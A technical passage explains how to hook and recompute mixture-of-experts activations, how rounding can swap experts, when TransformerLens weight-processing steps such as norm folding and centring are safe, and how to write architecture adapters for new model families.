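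### Stacked expert tensors

Hugging Face's older Mixtral code held the experts in a `ModuleList`, PyTorch's list container for modules. Each expert had three linear modules named `w1`, `w2` and `w3`. In the conversion code of Ollama, a program for running models locally, `w1` is the gate, `w2` the down projection and `w3` the up projection, so `w2` runs last despite its number. A wrapper could hook the input of `experts[3].w2` to read expert 3's neurons for the tokens routed to it.

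Version 5 of Transformers replaced these modules with large tensors to make inference faster. For Mixtral, it merges every expert's `w1` and `w3` into `mlp.experts.gate_up_proj` while loading the checkpoint, as *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* explains. The training library VeOmni documents the resulting layout in *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, and with Mixtral's sizes it comes to:

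| Weights | Before | Stacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 8 modules, each [14336, 4096] | First half of `gate_up_proj`, [8, 28672, 4096] |
| Up | 8 modules, each [14336, 4096] | Second half of `gate_up_proj` |
| Down | 8 modules, each [4096, 14336] | `down_proj`, [8, 4096, 14336] |

Studying the weights is as easy as before, because `gate_up_proj[3]` contains expert 3's gate and up matrices. But PyTorch attaches forward hooks to modules, and expert 3 is now a slice of a tensor, so it can't have its own hook.

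The code that multiplies the matrices determines whether an expert's activations are available to a hook. Hugging Face's *Experts backends* documentation for version 5.12 describes several options. The `eager` backend loops over the selected experts and applies each one to its tokens. `grouped_mm` sorts the tokens by expert and processes them together, while `batched_mm` copies the chosen experts' weights for every token. The `sonicmoe` backend fuses the routed forward pass, including the activation function, into special GPU kernels, so a hook has no separate step to attach to.

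The choice is like the one between eager attention and faster attention kernels. A researcher can select the loop with `experts_implementation="eager"` when loading the model, or later with `set_experts_implementation("eager")`. The loop alone does not provide a hook point, because each expert's neurons are still local variables inside one function. nnterp also reads attention patterns from a local variable, and the same technique could probably reach these neurons, but for MLPs its standard names include only the output of the whole layer.

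#### How the libraries responded

TransformerLens' Mixtral adapter does not map the individual experts separately. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/supported_architectures/mixtral.py* (2026), a May 2026 listing of the adapter, notes that the experts are stacked tensors rather than a list. The adapter therefore wraps the whole layer and maps only the router, under the name `gate`.

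Two details of this adapter may cause problems with recent versions of Transformers. It looks for the layer under the old name, `block_sparse_moe`, although the merged weights belong to a module called `mlp`. It also treats the router as a plain linear layer that returns one tensor, whereas vLLM's code for running Transformers models relies on a router that returns the chosen weights and expert ids. With such a router, editing logits at its output would come too late to change which experts are chosen. These points come from comparing the code with the documentation, so anyone studying Mixtral on the bridge should check that the layer loads and that `gate.hook_out` gives logits.

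Other projects handle both layouts or convert between them. The same vLLM code checks whether it received a `ModuleList` or a set of three-dimensional tensors, and whether the tensors are transposed.

LLM Compressor, the vLLM project's tool for quantizing models, splits each stacked tensor back into separate linear layers for the experts because most quantization methods expect two-dimensional matrices, according to vLLM's *Adding MoE Support*. Many checkpoints still store the experts separately, and for some architectures the tool skips the step that merges them. For the rest, it loads the stacked model and then splits it, which is slower but works for nearly all MoE models. Its tests compare the outputs before and after the conversion.

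An interpretability library could do the same to get one module per expert again, but the model would be slower and would no longer do all of its arithmetic with Hugging Face's code.

For a single expert, recomputing its activations is simpler. This code does so for expert 3 in layer 5 of OLMoE:

```python
layer = hf_model.model.layers[5].mlp
saved = {}
handle = layer.register_forward_pre_hook(lambda module, args: saved.update(u=args[0]))
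hf_model(tokens)
handle.remove()

W = layer.experts.gate_up_proj[3]                     # [2048, 2048]
gate, linear = (saved["u"] @ W.T).chunk(2, dim=-1)    # each [batch, pos, 1024]
neurons = F.silu(gate) * linear
output = neurons @ layer.experts.down_proj[3].T       # [batch, pos, 2048]
```

It computes the neurons for every token, so one still has to discard the tokens that the router did not send to that expert. In OLMoE, leaving out the first `.T` raises no error, because each expert has 1,024 neurons and the stream has 2,048 coordinates, which happens to make the fused matrix square.

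DeepSeek-V3's shared expert is an ordinary gated MLP in its own module, so a plain PyTorch hook can read its neurons for every token without that workaround.

#### Two ways to remove an expert

Once a researcher has an expert's output, she can remove the expert's contribution by subtracting $g_iE_i(u)$ from the layer's output. Alternatively, she can set the expert's router logit to $-\infty$ before the top-k selection, so the router selects another expert in its place.

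Subtracting an expert's output and blocking the router from selecting that expert are different experiments. Under Mixtral's routing rule, with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for experts 0 to 3, subtracting expert 0's output leaves expert 1 with its weight of 0.269. Blocking expert 0 raises expert 1's weight to 0.731 and brings in expert 2 with a weight of 0.269. Subtraction therefore measures what the expert contributed to this token, while blocking measures how well the model performs without it. A small effect from blocking may only mean that the replacement expert has a similar output.

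### Rounding errors and near ties

Small errors usually stay small in a dense model, because its layers' outputs change gradually with their inputs. Top-k routing can switch abruptly from one expert to another after a tiny change in the logits. Suppose Mixtral's router gives three experts logits of 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000, with all other logits much lower. The first two experts get weights of 73% and 27%. If rounding raises the third logit by 0.002, the third expert replaces the second and gets the 27% weight.

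Changes of this size are common in half precision. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart in float16 and 0.008 apart in bfloat16. In bfloat16, the logits 1.001 and 1.000 both round to 1.000, so the choice between the two experts depends on how the program breaks ties.

If a router chooses different experts for a token, later routing choices can change too. The layer adds a different vector to the residual stream, so every later router receives a different input for that token. Later tokens can attend to that token, so their routing can also change. Earlier tokens are unaffected because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones.

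The number of chosen experts, $k$, limits the effect of a single swap. When the weights follow the order of the scores, the expert at the cut-off has the smallest weight, which is at most $1/k$ of the total, or half in Mixtral and one-eighth in OLMoE. But a router with 64 experts has more opportunities for near ties than one with 8. Because DeepSeek-V3 adds a bias to the scores when selecting experts, the expert at its cut-off can have a larger weight than the other chosen experts.

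TransformerLens attributes the relatively high variance of HookedTransformer's logit errors on half-precision Mixtral (a standard deviation of about 0.002) to expert swaps. The standard deviation does not show how often swaps occur, because it could come from errors of similar size on all tokens or from a few large errors among many tiny ones. If 999 logits in 1,000 were off by 0.001 and one by 0.05, the standard deviation would be under 0.002.

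TransformerLens recommends two remedies:

- **Skipping weight processing.** Processed weights give the same result in exact arithmetic but round differently. On the bridge, this means not calling `enable_compatibility_mode()`. In HookedTransformer, the user has to load the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`.
- **Using higher precision.** In 32-bit floats, a near tie has to be far closer before rounding can reverse it. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters, so its weights take up 187 GB in this format instead of 93 GB.

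Like weight processing, the experts backend can change which expert a token goes to. On a GPU, Hugging Face's `grouped_mm` backend automatically switches to `batched_mm` when the model starts generating. The two backends add numbers in different ways, so a token whose expert scores are nearly tied could go to one expert when the model generates it and to another when a researcher later feeds in the same text as a prompt. Setting the backend to `eager` for both runs removes this difference.

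When a mapped MoE model fails a logit comparison, the chosen experts are a good place to look. If the two models agree on every expert before the first bad token and differ there only between experts with nearly equal scores, rounding is the likely cause. A wrong routing rule would give errors on almost every token. (General tolerances are a matter for testing, and a later section covers them.)

### Studying individual experts

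In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) examined individual experts to test whether experts are easier to interpret than dense MLPs. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of LaTeX and program code. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers using only $k$ neurons, with $k$ from 1 to 64. If a single neuron is enough to predict a concept, that neuron may well be dedicated to it.

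The MoE models did better than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, and the gap was largest for single neurons. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, also did better than the dense OLMo-7B. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, did worse than models with sparser routing.

Part of this advantage may come from the selection procedure. The study reports the best layer for each concept, and in an MoE model the best expert within that layer. OLMoE has 16 × 64 = 1,024 experts to choose from, while a dense model has only its layers. The main text does not mention a separate data set for this choice. The classifiers for an expert also received only tokens that the router had sent there, so the router had already done some of the sorting. Herbst and colleagues did this to measure the expert's own representation, but it makes the comparison with dense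 models less direct.

#### Labelling experts

They then treated whole experts as the units of analysis. To find the texts that matter most to an expert, they ranked tokens by the size of what the expert adds to the residual stream:

$$g_i(u)\,\lVert E_i(u) \rVert$$

The router weight alone would not be enough, because a chosen expert can still return a vector close to zero. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read the 20 highest-ranking texts for each expert, along with the tokens the expert promoted in them, and wrote a one-sentence label. It then had to use the label to tell 10 new texts that activated the expert from 10 that activated other experts in the layer.

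The team labelled all 512 experts in 8 of OLMoE's layers, and every expert in three layers of each of two other models. For example, expert 17 in OLMoE's layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX, and an expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Most labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.8.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the experts affect predictions as their labels suggest. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert for fixed phrases should become active at the second "the" and promote "room". They built 20 such prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts and ranked all experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the logit of the target word.

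The labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight in most cases. A top-eight ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OLMoE uses only eight of its 64 experts for each token. The other 56 contribute nothing, so any chosen expert with a positive contribution automatically ranks in the top eight.

In the control condition, which used prompts written for other experts, the router left out the labelled expert 80% of the time. If OLMoE used its experts equally often, it would leave out any given expert for 87.5% of tokens (56 of 64). The control result is therefore close to what one would expect from a random expert. The stronger evidence is that the router consistently picked the labelled expert on the prompts written for it.

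Direct contributions also leave out any effect through later layers. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking labels by ablating experts, and subtracting $g_iE_i(u)$ would be one way to do this.

The researchers conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. One argument is that experts in late layers looked more specialized when the vocabulary was sorted into 5,000 clusters than into 10. But merging categories can never raise their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between an expert's tokens and the layer's average, so a finer sorting should usually give a higher score whatever the experts do. The labels are better support for the conclusion.

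This study needed each expert's neurons, weight and output separately. The bridge's standard hook points give the router's output and the sum over all experts, so a researcher could not reproduce the study from them. A researcher can recompute these values from the stacked tensors, as in the OLMoE code above, but that code depends on the layout of one model family.

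## Deciding which weight changes to apply

After loading a model, a library can rewrite its weights to make them easier to read without changing the model's predictions. In GPT-2, for example, LayerNorm scales each coordinate of a vector before a neuron's input weights act on it, so a large weight may belong to a coordinate that LayerNorm has shrunk to almost nothing. TransformerLens includes four such changes in its default set. Each is harmless only under a condition that GPT-2 meets and some newer models don't.

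### Folding a norm into the next layer

Let $n$ be the vector after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. LayerNorm then applies its learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, and a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ reads the result:

$$(\gamma \odot n + \beta)W + b = n\,\underbrace{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W}_{W_{eff}} + \underbrace{\beta W + b}_{b_{eff}}$$

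Norm folding replaces $W$ and $b$ with $W_{eff}$ and $b_{eff}$ and drops $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the norm.

For example, the stream $x = (5, 1)$ has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, so $n = (1, -1)$. Suppose $\gamma = (2, 0.5)$, $\beta = (1, 2)$, and a neuron has input weights $(3, 4)$ and bias 1.

| Version | Weights | Bias | Neuron's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, reading $\gamma \odot n + \beta = (3, 1.5)$ | (3, 4) | 1 | 9 + 6 + 1 = 16 |
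| Folded, reading $n$ | (6, 2) | 1 + 3 + 8 = 12 | 6 − 2 + 12 = 16 |
| Folded and centred, reading $n$ | (2, −2) | 12 | 2 + 2 + 12 = 16 |

The coordinates of $n$ always sum to zero, so subtracting the same number from all of a neuron's weights doesn't change its output. In the last row, TransformerLens subtracts the weights' mean, which is 4.

The processed weights are more informative. If an earlier layer adds $(1, 1)$ to the stream, LayerNorm removes it, so it has no effect on the neuron. Its dot product with the processed weights is correctly 0, while its dot product with the original weights is 7, which wrongly suggests a strong effect.

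A program has to fold the shift before the scale, because $b_{eff}$ uses the original $W$. With the scaled weights $(6, 2)$, the bias would come out as 11 instead of 12. Some layers have no bias to fold the shift into. GPT-Neo has none on its queries, keys and values, so TransformerLens creates zero biases first, according to its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*.

After folding, the layer norm only centres and divides. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026) calls this reduced layer `LayerNormPre`. The division is nonlinear, so no weight matrix can absorb it. According to *further comments*, a note from the TransformerLens project, one can mostly treat the divisor as a constant unless the circuit under study accounts for a good fraction of the residual stream's norm.

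RMSNorm's scale folds into the reading weights in the same way, and *FlashNorm* (2024) uses this to speed up language models. But RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so they must not be centred. With $x = (5, 1)$, RMSNorm gives $n = (1.39, 0.28)$. The folded weights $(6, 2)$ then contribute 8.88 to the neuron's input, while the centred weights $(2, -2)$ would contribute 2.22.

#### Norms with no suitable next layer

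Folding a norm's scale into the weights that follow works only if every layer that takes the norm's output is linear and the scale is folded into all of them. In GPT-2's attention, these layers are the query, key and value matrices.

In a mixture of experts, the matrices that read the scaled vector are the router and each expert's gate and linear matrices, which total 17 per layer in Mixtral and 129 in OLMoE. If a program folded the scale into the experts but not the router, the router would receive an unscaled vector and could pick different experts.

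A norm after a layer has no matrix directly after it to fold the scale into, because its output goes straight into the residual stream. Folding the scale backwards into $W_O$ doesn't work either, because this changes the size that the norm divides by. In the earlier output-norm example, with $a = (3, 1)$ and a scale of $(0.5, 2)$, the model adds $(0.67, 0.89)$ to the stream. With the scale folded backwards, it would add $(0.85, 1.13)$, which has the right direction but the wrong length, by a factor that varies from token to token. Query-key norms have the same problem.

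Shortformer-style models are a less common exception because they add a position vector to the input of the query and key matrices after the norm. Folding the norm's scale into those matrices would rescale the position vector too.

### Centring the weights that write to the stream

If every norm subtracts the mean, adding the same number to all coordinates of the stream has no effect. A library can therefore subtract the mean from every vector that a component writes:

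$$W_O \leftarrow W_O - \mathrm{mean}(W_O), \qquad b_O \leftarrow b_O - \mathrm{mean}(b_O)$$

Centering $W_O$ subtracts each row's mean, taken over the d_model axis, from that row. The same change applies to $W_E$, $W_{pos}$, $W_{out}$ and $b_{out}$. Every vector in GPT-2's residual stream then has a mean of zero at every layer.

In the example, centring turns $(5, 1)$ into $(2, -2)$. LayerNorm turns both into $(1, -1)$, so the model's predictions stay the same. RMSNorm turns the first into $(1.39, 0.28)$ and the second into $(1, -1)$, so centring would change what Llama or Gemma computes. A single RMSNorm in a model is enough to rule out centring.

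### Centring the unembedding

This step subtracts the mean over the vocabulary from each row of $W_U$ and does the same to the unembedding bias. This shifts every logit at a given position by the same amount. The probabilities stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

A softcap on the final logits breaks this. If the logits of 25 and 20 from the softcapping example are the whole vocabulary, centring turns them into 2.5 and −2.5, which the cap hardly changes:

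| | Odds without centring | Odds after centring |
|---|---|---|
| No softcap | 148 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| Softcap of 30 | 20 to 1 | 147 to 1 |

For Gemma 2, centring the unembedding would therefore change the probabilities.

### Folding value biases

With $u$ for the input to attention, head $h$ has the weighted values

$$z^h_i = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\big(u_jW_V^h + b_V^h\big) = \sum_j A^h_{ij}u_jW_V^h + \Big(\sum_j A^h_{ij}\Big)b_V^h$$

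If each row of the attention pattern sums to one, the last term is just $b_V^h$, whatever the head attends to. The head then adds the constant $b_V^hW_O^h$ to the stream at every position. A library can move these constants into the layer's output bias and set the value biases to zero:

$$b_O \leftarrow b_O + \sum_h b_V^hW_O^h$$

With grouped-query attention, folding the value biases means multiplying each shared bias by the output matrix of every query head that uses it. Norm folding has to come first because it adds $\beta W_V$ to the value biases. In the opposite order, the model would still be correct, but its value biases would be nonzero again.

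Attention sinks violate the condition that a head's visible attention weights sum to 1. In gpt-oss, which has value biases, a head whose visible weights sum to 0.60 adds only $0.60\,b_V^hW_O^h$. Folding the value bias into the output bias would add the full $b_V^hW_O^h$, and the error would vary with how much attention the sink takes.

A fifth option, `refactor_factored_attn_matrices`, is off by default. It uses a singular value decomposition to rewrite $W_V^hW_O^h$ as a product in which $W_O^h$ preserves vector lengths, so $z^h$ has the same length as the head's output. It does something similar for $W_Q^hW_K^{h\top}$. The version 2 code does not allow this for rotary models, where the QK matrix depends on the distance between tokens.

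### Which cases the code checks

TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, a listing of the version 2 code from January 2025, contains all of these steps in full. By May 2026, HookedTransformer had handed the arithmetic to a class called `ProcessWeights`, which the bridge also uses. The table combines the checks in the two versions:

| Feature | Steps at risk | HookedTransformer |
|---|---|---|
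| RMSNorm | Centring reading and writing weights | Skipped both in version 2 |
| Mixture of experts | Norm folding | Skips it for the whole model |
| OLMo 2's norms after each layer | Norm folding, centring writing weights | Skips both |
| Softcap on the final logits | Centring the unembedding | Skips it |
| Shortformer positions | Norm folding | Skips it, and both kinds of centring |
| Weights saved after folding | Norm folding | Skips it |
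| Attention sinks | Value-bias folding | No check in version 2 |
| Gated MLP after a LayerNorm with a shift | Norm folding | No check in version 2 |

The warning that norm weights "can't be folded" in mixture-of-experts models is too strong. The attention norms and the final norm feed the same components as in any other model, and the MLP norm could be folded into the router and experts. OLMo 2's final norm also comes directly before the unembedding, so it could be folded on its own. The library detects OLMo 2 by its class name, so it would miss another model with the same norm placement.

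In a gated MLP, the version 2 code folds $\beta W_{in}$ into the bias `b_in` and then deletes $\beta$. It doesn't add $\beta W_{gate}$ anywhere, so the gate loses its shift. This doesn't affect Llama, whose RMSNorm has no shift, but it would change the output of a model that combines a gated MLP with an ordinary LayerNorm.

Some of Nanda's early models have LayerNorm in their blocks and RMSNorm before the unembedding, because of a bug in his training script, according to a code comment. Version 2 correctly leaves their writing weights unchanged, but its folding function still centres the unembedding's reading weights, which appears to change these models' predictions.

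The checks for OLMo 2, softcaps and Shortformer are in `from_pretrained`. A user who loads a model without processing and later calls `process_weights_()` bypasses them, according to TransformerLens' code. HookedTransformer no longer checks for RMSNorm before centring writing weights. `ProcessWeights` may contain this check, but its documentation doesn't mention it.

### From processing on load to compatibility mode

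`HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` applies all four default steps unless the user turns them off. TransformerBridge keeps the raw weights, so that logits and activations match Hugging Face's, and the processing flags have moved to another method:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()       # the four default steps
```

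According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, this call changes the weights in place, and the only way to get the raw weights back is to load the model again. Users should also call it only once. (The stated reason is that a second call repeats the centring. Subtracting a mean of zero would be harmless, but folding a scale twice would not.)

Processed logits don't match Hugging Face's because processing centres the unembedding, so with `center_unembed=False` the two should agree. The same guide attributes the mismatch to folding, but folding changes the weights without changing the logits, apart from rounding.

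In TransformerLens' source code, the bridge's constructor already registers the old hook names, so they shouldn't depend on this call, contrary to the guide.

An adapter can use its `preprocess_weights` method to transform the weights before the shared steps run. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026) gives Gemma's embedding scale as an example. This method would be a natural place to fold a norm into a router and its experts.

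The guide lists no exception for softcaps or sinks, and `center_unembed` and `fold_value_biases` are both on by default. It is safer to turn off the first for Gemma 2 and the second for gpt-oss. A comparison of log probabilities shows whether the remaining steps are harmless:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("google/gemma-2-2b")
tokens = bridge.to_tokens("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of")
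before = bridge(tokens).log_softmax(-1)
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode(center_unembed=False)
after = bridge(tokens).log_softmax(-1)
print((before - after).abs().max())
```

The result should be no larger than rounding error. If it is larger, one can reload the model and try one flag at a time. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing` module automates this by testing each flag alone and then in combinations.

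### Analyses that depend on the setting

Processing leaves GPT-2's probabilities alone but changes many of the activations that researchers cache:

| Activation in GPT-2 | Processed value |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | Raw value minus its mean over coordinates |
| Output of a norm | Lacks $\gamma$ and $\beta$ |
| Queries, keys, attention scores and patterns | Same |
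| Values and weighted values $z$ | Raw value minus a constant vector for each head |
| MLP neurons | Same |
| Logits | Raw value minus their mean over the vocabulary |

In a Llama model, the residual stream and the attention values stay the same, because the library shouldn't centre the weights that write to the stream and the model's attention has no value biases.

Centring can greatly change the length of a stream vector and the angle between two vectors. The vectors $(5, 1)$ and $(1, 5)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.38. After centring they become $(2, -2)$ and $(-2, 2)$, which point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity after centring is the better guide to which vectors GPT-2's later layers can distinguish, since the mean never reaches them.

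#### Direct logit attribution

Code for direct logit attribution often leaves out the final norm's $\gamma$, which is correct only if $W_U$ already contains it. Suppose a component's output is $(1, -1)$ after division by the norm's scale factor, the token's column of $W_U$ is $(1, 3)$, and $\gamma = (2, 0.5)$. Leaving out $\gamma$ gives a contribution of $1 - 3 = -2$, but the true contribution is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$.

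`tokens_to_residual_directions` returns columns of $W_U$, which can be misleading if the norm isn't folded, according to TransformerLens. In TransformerBridge, the norm isn't folded for any model before processing. In HookedTransformer, it isn't folded for OLMo 2 and mixture-of-experts models, even with the default settings.

According to TransformerLens, raw weights produce wrong attributions, but multiplying in $\gamma$ by hand also fixes them. The logit lens, which turns the stream at a middle layer into token predictions, needs no fix if the code passes the stream through the model's own final norm and unembedding, because the norm applies $\gamma$. The probabilities are then the same with either set of weights.

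Centring the unembedding also changes single-logit attributions. If a component adds 3 to the logit for "Paris", 1 to the logit for "Rome" and an average of 2.5 across all tokens, its contributions after centring are 0.5 for "Paris" and −1.5 for "Rome". The difference between the two is 2 before and after centring, so results about logit differences stay the same.

#### Silencing a head

The code in the first section silences a head by setting $z$ to zero. With raw weights, this also removes the head's constant contribution, $b_V^hW_O^h$. With processed weights, the constant is part of $b_O$ and stays in the model. The same experiment on GPT-2 can therefore give different predictions on the bridge and in HookedTransformer, although the two agree on every prompt when no activations are edited. Setting an attention weight to zero without rescaling the rest of the row has the same problem. Replacing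 $z$ with its average over many prompts avoids the problem, because the average contains the constant whenever $z$ does.

#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Suppose someone trained one on GPT-2's processed residual stream, and a feature's encoder weights are $(1, 0.5)$. The processed vector $(2, -2)$ gives the feature an input of 1, but the raw vector $(5, 1)$ gives it 5.5, so a feature that should be inactive could become active. The autoencoder was also not trained to reproduce the mean, so its reconstruction error would grow.

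For a residual stream with LayerNorm throughout, such as GPT-2's, the correction is exact and takes one line:

```python
x = x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
```

A researcher who then writes the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model doesn't need to restore the mean, since every later norm removes it. An autoencoder trained on $z$ needs a different correction, subtracting each head's constant vector, while one trained on MLP neurons needs no correction.

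## Writing an adapter for a new architecture

An architecture adapter's constructor sets config attributes, maps a Hugging Face model's components to the standard names, and declares weight conversions. One adapter covers a whole model family, so the adapter for GPT-2 small also loads GPT-2 XL.

TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* says developers waste the most time by coding before they understand the architecture. It advises them to read every `__init__` and `forward` in Hugging Face's code and to list every difference from the closest existing adapter.

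### Reading the model and setting the config

Suppose Llama 3 8B were new. The following code prints its config and module tree. The "meta" device builds the modules without downloading or storing any weights:

```python
config = AutoConfig.from_pretrained("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B")
print(config)
with torch.device("meta"):
    hf_model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_config(config)
for name, module in hf_model.named_modules():
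    print(name, type(module).__name__)
```

The config gives the sizes under Hugging Face's names, such as `hidden_size` for `d_model` and `intermediate_size` for `d_mlp`. The adapter then records what the sizes don't show:

```python
self.cfg.normalization_type = "RMS"
self.cfg.uses_rms_norm = True
self.cfg.final_rms = True
self.cfg.positional_embedding_type = "rotary"
self.cfg.gated_mlp = True
self.cfg.attn_only = False
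self.cfg.eps_attr = "variance_epsilon"
```

The last line specifies the attribute that stores $\epsilon$ in Llama's norm modules. In other models, this attribute is named `eps` or `layer_norm_eps`, even when their norms are otherwise identical.

Module names are a poor guide to what a model computes. LG AI Research's EXAONE 3 has GPT-2's outer names (`transformer.wte`, `transformer.h`, `transformer.ln_f`), but its blocks have a gated MLP, with the gate in `c_fc_0` and the linear branch in `c_fc_1`.

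The guide's advice on which adapter to start from also needs checking. It recommends the GPT-2 adapter for GPT-J and GPT-Neo, but unlike GPT-2, both store separate query, key and value matrices, and GPT-J uses rotary embeddings. The Llama adapter is closer to GPT-J's attention.

The TransformerLens instructions for models with grouped-query attention include copying `n_key_value_heads` from `cfg` to `self.cfg`. In the April 2026 code, this line does nothing because the base class stores the same object under both names. The config must still contain the value, because without it TransformerLens uses the number of query heads instead. For Llama 3 8B, it would then split the 1,024 rows of the key matrix into 32 heads of width 32 instead of 8 heads of width 128.

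### Mapping the components

The component mapping is a dictionary from standard names to bridge components, and each component has the Hugging Face path as its `name`. Paths inside a block are relative to the block. The table puts TransformerLens' mappings for Llama and GPT-2 side by side:

| Standard name | Llama | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| `embed` | `model.embed_tokens` | `transformer.wte` |
| `pos_embed` | – | `transformer.wpe` |
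| `rotary_emb` | `model.rotary_emb` | – |
| `blocks` | `model.layers` | `transformer.h` |
| `ln1` | `input_layernorm` | `ln_1` |
| `attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` |
| `attn.q`, `attn.k`, `attn.v` | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` | Parts of `c_attn` |
| `attn.o` | `o_proj` | `c_proj` |
| `ln2` | `post_attention_layernorm` | `ln_2` |
| `mlp` | `mlp` | `mlp` |
| `mlp.gate` | `gate_proj` | – |
| `mlp.in` | `up_proj` | `c_fc` |
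| `mlp.out` | `down_proj` | `c_proj` |
| `ln_final` | `model.norm` | `transformer.ln_f` |
| `unembed` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

For Llama's `attn` entry, the adapter can build the attention component and its four projections like this:

```python
projections = {letter: LinearBridge(name=f"{letter}_proj") for letter in "qkvo"}
attention = PositionEmbeddingsAttentionBridge(
    name="self_attn",
    submodules=projections,
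    config=self.cfg,
    requires_position_embeddings=True,
    requires_attention_mask=True,
)
```

The choice of class matters as much as the names. `PositionEmbeddingsAttentionBridge` is for attention layers that receive rotary angles, and `JointQKVAttentionBridge` is for GPT-2's fused matrix. The guide discourages new component classes unless the model's forward pass differs fundamentally from what existing classes can express.

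One can check a path by calling `adapter.translate_transformer_lens_path("blocks.5.attn.W_Q")`, which should return `model.layers.5.self_attn.q_proj.weight`. `convert_hf_key_to_tl_key` converts in the opposite direction, but it is less useful here because the April code translates only as far as the attention module and returns `blocks.5.attn.q_proj.weight`, which mixes the two naming schemes.

### Rearranging the weights

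PyTorch's linear layers store a weight matrix with one row per output and one column per input. The standard form uses a separate matrix for each head, with inputs as rows. For query weights, the conversion rule is `"(n h) m -> n m h"`, where `n` is the number of heads, `h` is the width of a head and `m` is the width of the residual stream.

Take a layer with two heads of width 2 and a residual stream of width 3:

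$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 4 & 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 & 9 \\ 10 & 11 & 12 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left side of the rule, `(n h) m`, reads the four rows as two heads with two consecutive rows each. The right side puts the head axis first and transposes each head's part:

$$W_Q^0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 2 & 5 \\ 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_Q^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 10 \\ 8 & 11 \\ 9 & 12 \end{pmatrix}$$

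The order inside the brackets matters. With `(h n) m`, head 0 would get the first and third rows, and the result would have the same shape.

The key and value rules are the same except that `n` is the number of key-value heads. The output matrix has its heads along the columns, so its rule is `"m (n h) -> n h m"`. `self._qkvo_weight_conversions()` generates all four rules for a model with four separate matrices.

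### Overrides and registration

Some models need changes that a mapping can't express. The base class has optional methods for these, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.architecture_adapter module* describes when each one runs:

| Method | When it runs | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| `prepare_loading` | Before Hugging Face loads the model | Patching a model's own code that fails under Transformers 5 |
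| `prepare_model` | After loading, before the bridge exists | Creating a module that the mapping expects |
| `setup_component_testing` | After the adapter exists | Giving attention components the rotary module |
| `preprocess_weights` | Before weight processing | Scaling Gemma's embeddings by $\sqrt{d_{model}}$ |

Llama needs only the third. Gemma 3 has two sets of rotary angles, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma3 module* gives every attention component the local set for these tests, because 85% of the layers use it. A test of a global layer alone therefore uses the wrong angles, but the comparison is still fair if both versions of the layer receive the same ones.

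The last step is registration. The developer imports the class in the package that holds the adapters and adds a line such as `"LlamaForCausalLM": LlamaArchitectureAdapter` to the factory that selects them. A third file, in the model registry, lists supported architectures and the organizations that publish each family's original models. Without the second list, the program that searches Hugging Face for models can drop an original with few downloads. (TransformerLens tells coding agents to register an adapter in four places, probably because the third file needs two entries.)

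According to the guide, the most common silent failure is forgetting to register the adapter, which means `boot_transformers` can't find it. Some models need little besides registration. For example, old T5 checkpoints have the class name `T5WithLMHeadModel` in their config, and the project supported them by pointing that name to the existing T5 adapter.

An adapter can also stay outside the library, which suits private models:

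```python
ArchitectureAdapterFactory.register_adapter("MyModelForCausalLM", MyArchitectureAdapter)
```

The name an adapter is registered under must match the `architectures` field in the model's `config.json`. According to TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration*, a Python package can declare its adapter in `pyproject.toml` instead of calling `register_adapter`, and TransformerLens finds it on first use. An adapter declared this way can't replace a built-in one, but one registered with `register_adapter` can.

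### Splitting a fused QKV matrix

GPT-2's `c_attn` produces queries, keys and values in a single multiplication, so an adapter has to say which part belongs to which head. GPT-NeoX also has a fused matrix, `query_key_value`, but groups its contents differently. With two heads of width 2, the twelve outputs come in this order:

| Outputs | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–9 | 10–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
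| GPT-2 | $q^0$ | $q^1$ | $k^0$ | $k^1$ | $v^0$ | $v^1$ |
| GPT-NeoX | $q^0$ | $k^0$ | $v^0$ | $q^1$ | $k^1$ | $v^1$ |

GPT-2 groups the outputs by type, and GPT-NeoX groups them by head. The two matrices also have opposite orientations, because GPT-2 stores its weights with inputs as rows. The rules for models with 12 heads are:

```python
# GPT-2
W_Q, W_K, W_V = einops.rearrange(c_attn, "m (qkv n h) -> qkv n m h", qkv=3, n=12)
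# Pythia-160m
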